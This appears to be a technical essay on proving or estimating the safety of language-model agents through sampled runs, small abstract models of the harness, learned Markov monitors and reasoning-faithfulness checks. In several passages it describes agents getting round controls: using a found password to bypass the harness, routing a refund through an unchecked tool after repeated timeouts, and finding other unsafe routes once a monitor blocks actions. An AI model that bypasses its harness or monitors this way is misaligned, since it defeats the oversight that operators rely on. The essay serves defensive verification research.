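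Without checks, 51 of 100 chains ended correctly. In a separate comparison with checks every four steps, 99 of 100 did. The checker was an ordinary program that computed the exact result of each segment. No such program exists for most of the work agents do, so their harnesses can check only weaker conditions, such as whether tests pass, and a segment can meet these and still be wrong.

Splitting a run into segments can also bound the probability that it breaks the safety rule. If each of 50 segments breaks the rule with probability at most p from every permitted starting state, the whole run breaks it with probability at most 50p. To keep that bound to 1%, p must be at most 0.02%. Liu, Chong and colleagues' method for conversations failed to establish a bound that holds from every permitted starting state, including the worst.

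### Sampling whole runs

Sampling avoids the analysis of branches altogether. A tester runs the agent n times under realistic conditions and checks each finished trace. Suppose a run breaks the rule with probability p. The chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

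The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 300 clean runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs break the rule, and after 3,000, fewer than 0.1%.

This calculation does not depend on the number of tokens in each run, the number of branches, or how the model works inside. Longer runs do take more computation. For example, if each run processes 2 million tokens, 3,000 runs process 6 billion.

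A few successful runs are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. METR runs an agent six times on each task, and even if all six runs succeed, the upper bound on its chance of failing that task is 39%. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure. Similarly, METR says it doesn't publish time horizons at 99% reliability because measuring them accurately would require many more tasks.

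Splitting a run into segments helps with proofs but makes sampling less efficient. To show by sampling that each of 50 segments fails at most 0.02% of the time, a tester needs 15,000 clean samples of every segment. This takes as much work as 15,000 whole runs, yet it gives the same 1% bound on the failure rate of a whole run as 300 clean whole runs.

The guarantee holds only for runs drawn from the same distribution as the test runs. If the tester used ordinary requests and harmless web pages, the guarantee doesn't cover pages an attacker writes to mislead the agent. A new model version, a different tool or a higher token limit also changes the distribution, and the tester has to start again. The tester also has to start again after a developer fixes a violation, because the earlier runs came from a different agent.

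The bound also depends on how many violations the checker detects. If it detects only half, 300 apparently clean runs support a bound of about 2% rather than 1%. Even a small probability of failure per run can mean regular failures in a widely used product. At 100,000 runs a day, an agent that breaks a rule in 0.1% of runs will break it about 100 times a day.

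## Replacing the agent with a small abstract model

An agent may write thousands of tokens before it calls a tool, but many safety rules concern only the call. To check such a rule, a verifier can ignore those tokens and track a few facts that calls can change, such as whether a customer has logged in. The abstract model has one state for each combination of these facts. Its size doesn't depend on the length of the trace, and it can be small enough to check exhaustively.

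### When a proof about the abstract model covers the agent

*Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li et al., 2025) describes an abstraction as a function α that maps each configuration c of the agent (its control state, its memory and the harness's records) to one of a finite number of abstract states. If the agent in configuration c can receive an input, take an action and end up in configuration c′, the abstract model must have a transition from α(c) to α(c′) with the same input and action.

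Under this condition, the abstract model is sound. Each step of a real run has a counterpart in the abstract model, so the whole run matches a path through it. The verifier labels an abstract state unsafe if any configuration in it is unsafe. If no path reaches an unsafe state, no run of the agent reaches an unsafe configuration.

Some paths in the abstract model match no real run, because a path can enter an abstract state through one configuration and leave it through another, even if no single run could do both. A violation in the abstract model may therefore be impossible in reality, in which case the verifier has to split the state or answer "unknown". A transition missing from the abstract model is worse, because the agent may take it and the proof doesn't cover anything that follows.

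### A refund agent with eight states

Suppose a customer-service agent can check a customer's identity, look up an order and issue a refund. The harness records three yes-or-no facts: whether the customer is authenticated, whether the agent has issued a refund, and whether the run has spent its budget of 50 tool calls. It applies these rules:

| Tool call | The harness runs it if | Facts it can change |
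|---|---|---|
| Check identity | The budget isn't spent | Authenticated, budget spent |
| Look up order | The budget isn't spent | Budget spent |
| Issue refund | The customer is authenticated, there is no refund yet and the budget isn't spent | Refund issued, budget spent |

Three yes-or-no facts give at most 2³ = 8 abstract states. All three facts start as "no", and the calls can reach six of the states. The other two, in which an unauthenticated customer has been issued a refund, are unreachable because only the refund call can change the second fact, and the harness runs that call only when the first fact is "yes". The agent therefore never issues a refund before authentication, whatever the language model writes and however long the run is.

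The proof depends on how the harness sets the facts. "Authenticated" must come from the identity service's reply, since a customer could persuade the language model to write that the check succeeded. Every payment must also go through the harness. If the agent has a shell and can find the payment system's password, it can bypass the harness and make a transition that the abstract model lacks. The argument also assumes that a login never expires. If logins can expire, a customer may properly receive a refund and be unauthenticated later, so the rule must require authentication at the moment of the refund call.

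The same model can't prove that the agent eventually issues the right refund. Whether a refund is right depends on the order, the amount and the customer's complaint, and the three facts record none of these. A developer could add a fact such as "the amount is at most the price paid" and have the harness enforce it, but no simple program can decide whether the customer deserves the money. The model also can't prove that the agent eventually issues any refund, because it doesn't count calls and so includes a path on which the agent looks up orders forever. Replacing the third fact with a counter from 0 to 50 gives 204 states and proves that every run ends. A run can still end without a refund, because a harness that only blocks calls can't make the language model choose the right call.

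Some rules depend on facts that tool calls don't supply directly. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) applies this approach to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. It converts messages and tool arguments into events labelled with the category of data and the purpose of using it. A program around the tool loop checks each event against the rules and blocks any that break them. The checking uses existing tools, and the main contribution is the conversion from text to events. That conversion is also the weak point of any proof. If it labels a medical record as a delivery address, the checker may apply the rules correctly and still allow a use of the record that they forbid.

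### Bounded memory, stacks and files

The refund model works because three facts are enough for its rule. Other rules depend on more of what the agent remembers, so the form of its memory determines which tools can analyse it exactly. Koohestani, Li and colleagues sort agents by the memory their harness allows, and describe the set of possible traces for each kind:

| Memory that lasts between steps | Possible traces | What a verifier can do |
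|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount | A regular language | Decide which states the agent can reach, and compute probabilities with a Markov chain or Markov decision process |
| A stack of unfinished subtasks | A context-free language | Decide reachability with a pushdown model, but not always whether two agents have the same traces |
| Files that can grow without limit, with free reading and writing | A recursively enumerable language | Check runs of limited length, or use a finite abstraction |

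They illustrate this with an agent that books a flight to London for under $500. The simplest version stores a destination, a date and a budget, each from a finite list, so a finite automaton can describe its traces. A second version can interrupt the booking to check the user's calendar and then resume it. If subtasks can contain further subtasks to any depth, every return must match the latest unfinished call, as a closing bracket matches an opening one. A pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack, can check this at unlimited depth, but a finite automaton cannot. A third version takes notes without limit and rereads them in any order. A program can list all the traces this agent could produce, but no program can determine, for every trace, whether it is on that list.

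An agent's class depends on how a developer configures the harness. For example, Koohestani, Li and colleagues put ReAct, a common pattern that alternates reasoning with tool calls, in the first class if its history is bounded and in the third if it can reread an unlimited store.

Viriyasuthee puts ReAct in the middle class instead. In that analysis, an agent with a finite context that divides its goal into nested subgoals is a pushdown automaton, provided that each subgoal has only a limited number of subgoals and the agent can't rewrite earlier results. The two papers make different assumptions about what ReAct can reread, so the disagreement is about the harness rather than the mathematics. Viriyasuthee also finds that retrieval from past steps makes an agent Turing complete only if its references can grow without limit. Ordinary document retrieval, in which the query has to fit in the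 current context, doesn't add this power.

Restricting memory can make an agent much slower. In Viriyasuthee's comparison, the nested agents take time on the order of 2^N to work through N tasks that depend on one another, while agents that can retrieve earlier results take time on the order of N² log N. For example, each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, so an agent that recalculates both every time needs about 1.7 million calls to find the 30th, while an agent that can look up old results needs to calculate each number only once.

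A developer can sometimes get a proof without accepting this drawback. The three classes describe the agent's exact set of traces, whereas a sound abstract model may also allow traces the agent can't produce. The refund agent could keep unlimited notes and the proof about the eight-state model would still hold, because the notes can't change what the harness blocks.

### Unrestricted choice and learned probabilities

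The refund proof treats the language model as an unrestricted choice, so the model may request any tool at any step. This assumption is sound because it covers whatever the real model does. But it doesn't show what the agent is likely to do, so the probability that the agent ever issues a refund could be anything from 0 to 1.

The alternative is to estimate probabilities from past runs. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) presents a monitor that records an agent's tool calls, converts them into transitions between developer-defined states, and keeps a running estimate of how often each transition occurs. The monitor builds a Markov decision process from these estimates, and the model checker Storm then computes values such as the highest probability of success. In the paper's example, a program-repair agent that has just formed a hypothesis searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar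 function calls 25% of the time.

Such a model can support useful forecasts, but it isn't sound. Suppose the agent takes a dangerous step on 0.5% of its visits to some state. After 200 independent recorded visits, there is a 37% chance that the step has never occurred. If the monitor treats unseen transitions as impossible, it will then report zero probability of danger. Koohestani acknowledges that runtime verification can't prove properties of unobserved paths.

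In *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) replace the developer's states with learned ones. A decision tree splits the recorded situations by questions such as "has the agent written any files?", picking those that best predict the next tool call. They plan to split a state further when the model checker reports a violation that no recorded trace supports, but have not yet implemented this step. In a test on randomised file operations, the prototype detected runs with unusual lengths or unusual ratios of reads to writes, but raised many false alarms about the ratios.

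The name *TriCEGAR* refers to counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established method for checking programs. In *Refinement of Trace Abstraction*, Heizmann, Hoenicke and Podelski start with a set that contains every possible trace of a program. When they find a bad trace in this set, they try to prove that the program can't produce it. If they succeed, they build an automaton that removes it along with others that are impossible for the same reason. Since they remove only impossible traces, the set always contains all the real ones. *TriCEGAR* gives up this guarantee because it starts from recorded traces and calls a violation spurious if nobody has seen it. A successful check therefore covers only the recorded traces, as the paper's appendix states.

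The choice of query also matters. Suppose one tool fails 5% of the time and an alternative fails 0.1% of the time. If the agent may choose either, its minimum probability of failure is 0.1% and its maximum is 5%. The *TriCEGAR* prototype computes the minimum probability of failure and the maximum probability of success, which both assume the best possible choices. The paper suggests such bounds as conservative indicators of risk, but a conservative estimate would use the maximum probability of failure.

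A compromise is to leave the language model's choices unrestricted and use probabilities only for components whose reliability can be measured. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) do this for rules that rely on imperfect detectors, such as a program that looks for personal data. Suppose a leak happens only if two detectors both fail, and they miss 1% and 2% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would fail in 0.02% of cases. But the same unusual message might fool both, so the probability could be as high as 1%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute upper bounds that hold however the errors are correlated. The bounds still depend on correct error rates, and an attacker who chooses the messages can raise those rates.

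### History that the abstract state leaves out

More data can't fix a learned model if the agent's next step depends on something that the abstract state doesn't record. Suppose each refund call times out with probability 10%. After the first timeout the agent always tries again. After a second, it always sends the money through another tool that has no checks. Now take 1,000 runs with exactly the expected results:

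- There are 100 first timeouts, and the agent tries again each time.
- Ten of the second attempts also time out, and the agent bypasses the checks each time.

An abstract model with a single "timed out" state merges the two situations. That state has 110 visits and ten bypasses, so the estimated probability of a bypass is about 9% per visit. From the start of a run, the learned chain correctly predicts an eventual bypass with probability 1%. But a monitor needs a prediction during the run, and for any run in the "timed out" state the chain predicts an eventual bypass with probability 10%. That is correct after the first timeout, but after the second the true probability is 100%.

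The chain is also wrong if conditions change. If half of all calls time out, the agent will bypass the checks in 25% of runs, but changing the timeout probability in the learned chain to 50% gives a prediction of only 8.3%.

Adding the number of timeouts to the state would solve this problem, but a language model's next action can depend on anything in its context, and nobody knows in advance which details matter. Koohestani, Li and colleagues call an abstraction exact for control if configurations with the same abstract state always allow the same transitions. A correct Markov chain also requires those transitions to have the same probabilities. Their theory ensures this by requiring the finite state to include all stored information that can influence the agent's decisions. For an agent that rereads its whole conversation, the state would have to include that conversation, so the model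 would no longer be small.

The statistical guarantee in *ProbGuard* has the same weakness. The system describes each situation by a list of true-or-false facts and learns a Markov chain over these lists. With enough data, its theorem bounds the difference between a probability in the learned chain and the same probability in the true chain. The theorem therefore assumes that the agent is a Markov chain over the chosen facts, although the paper's definition of an agent lets its actions depend on the history of the interaction. The experiments on self-driving cars also used only 30 traces per scenario, which the paper describes as deliberately too few for the guarantee.

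In recorded traces, an agent's earlier actions help predict its next one. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) builds state machines from twelve public datasets of agent runs, with one state for each type of action plus a starting state. The machines have 7 to 43 states. On five of the datasets, knowing just the latest action left an average uncertainty of 0.93 bits about the next one, equivalent to choosing between 1.9 equally likely options. Adding a longer history of actions reduced this to 0.73 bits, or 1.7 options, so the latest action alone is not a complete state. The test used only the types of action, and the text may contain further information about what comes next.

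These machines are useful for spotting runs that are likely to fail, but they make poor safety models. Cho and colleagues' formula gives 693 independent traces as enough to observe all 51 transitions of one coding agent with 95% confidence, if each transition occurs in at least 1% of traces. For transitions that occur in one trace in a million, it requires about 7 million traces. The method also discards most transitions that occur only once in the data, but a safety check may need to find such rare actions.

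Cho and colleagues also report that a single machine perfectly reproduced the traces of four language models, and conclude that the harness shapes behaviour more than the language model does. The perfect score is weak evidence for this, because they built the machine from the traces of all four models. Machines built separately for each model shared 80 to 92% of their transitions, which is better evidence. Even if the harness determines which transitions are common, a safety proof must also cover the others.

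### Can readable reasoning define the states?

A verifier might try to recover the missing history from the agent's chain of thought. For example, it could give the refund agent a fourth fact, which is "yes" if the latest reasoning includes a plan to consult a supervisor before paying. Any program that labels text can define such a fact. The abstract model remains sound as long as it allows the same calls whether the fact is "yes" or "no", but then the fact doesn't help prove anything. To make the fact useful, the verifier would have to remove a transition, such as an immediate refund after a plan to consult a supervisor. That requires proof that the language model never makes this call after writing such a plan.

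How well an agent's written reasoning predicts its next action depends on the reasoning's faithfulness, meaning how well the text reflects the computation that selects the action. The evidence doesn't support a guarantee of faithfulness. Wadhwa and colleagues found risky answers after secure draft code, and Levy and colleagues cite accurate answers after irrelevant reasoning. A plan in the text may predict the next action well on most runs, but a proof also has to cover the runs where it doesn't.

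A verifier with access to the network's internal values could look for signs of faulty reasoning there. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced parts of each layer with an approximation whose components are easier to interpret, and traced how these components influenced each reasoning step. A classifier then used the shape of the resulting graph to predict whether the step was correct. These are the results, with the best score among ten simpler methods for comparison:

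| Task | Chance of ranking a wrong step above a correct one | Best simpler method | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92% | 76% | 37% |
| True-or-false logic | 76% | 59% | 79% |
| School maths problems | 70% | 63% | 80% |

Random guessing would score 50% in the first two columns of results, so the method clearly detects something. Changing individual components also corrected some of the model's mistakes, which suggests that those components helped cause them. But on school maths problems, a monitor that caught 95% of the wrong steps would also reject four out of five correct ones. The patterns differed greatly between types of task, and the researchers consider the method too expensive for routine use. The method also tests only whether a step is correct, and an agent that calculates a refund correctly may still pay a different amount.

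Language models can also translate a written plan into a formal model. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 convert each plan and its goals into a state machine and an LTL formula, which the model checker NuSMV then analysed. Of GPT-5's outputs, 6.9% were unusable. For plans with a usable translation, this method gave the right verdict on 95.9%, while GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 99.6% when asked directly whether each plan was valid. Some translations passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan, which gives the same false assurance as a mistranslated requirement.

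A safer design has the agent declare its plan in a form that the harness can enforce. For example, the agent could fill in a field with the order number and a maximum refund, and the harness could block any call that exceeds that maximum. The abstract model can then include the limit as a fact, even if the agent's reasoning was unfaithful.

### The state of practice

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language model agents. They found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules, although its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. No approach was sound, complete and scalable while also capturing the intended meaning of the rules and keeping the agent useful. Seven of the review's nine main claims rest on only one or two studies each and received the lowest certainty rating.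 *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of how to validate agents, found that most monitoring papers describe local safeguards and don't connect them to requirements, simulation and audit records.

Monitors can still reduce harm without a proof. In *ProbGuard*'s tests with a household agent, adding a warning to the prompt when the predicted risk was high cut unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. Halting the agent instead cut unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with the warning.

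Blocking individual actions can also leave an agent completing few tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out customer transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The refund agent could also find another unsafe route if a second tool grants store credit. A sound abstract model would have to include that tool, and the harness would have to apply the authentication rule to it as well. The agent then could not pay an unauthenticated customer by either route, but the proof would still not show that it ever helps a customer who is entitled to a refund.
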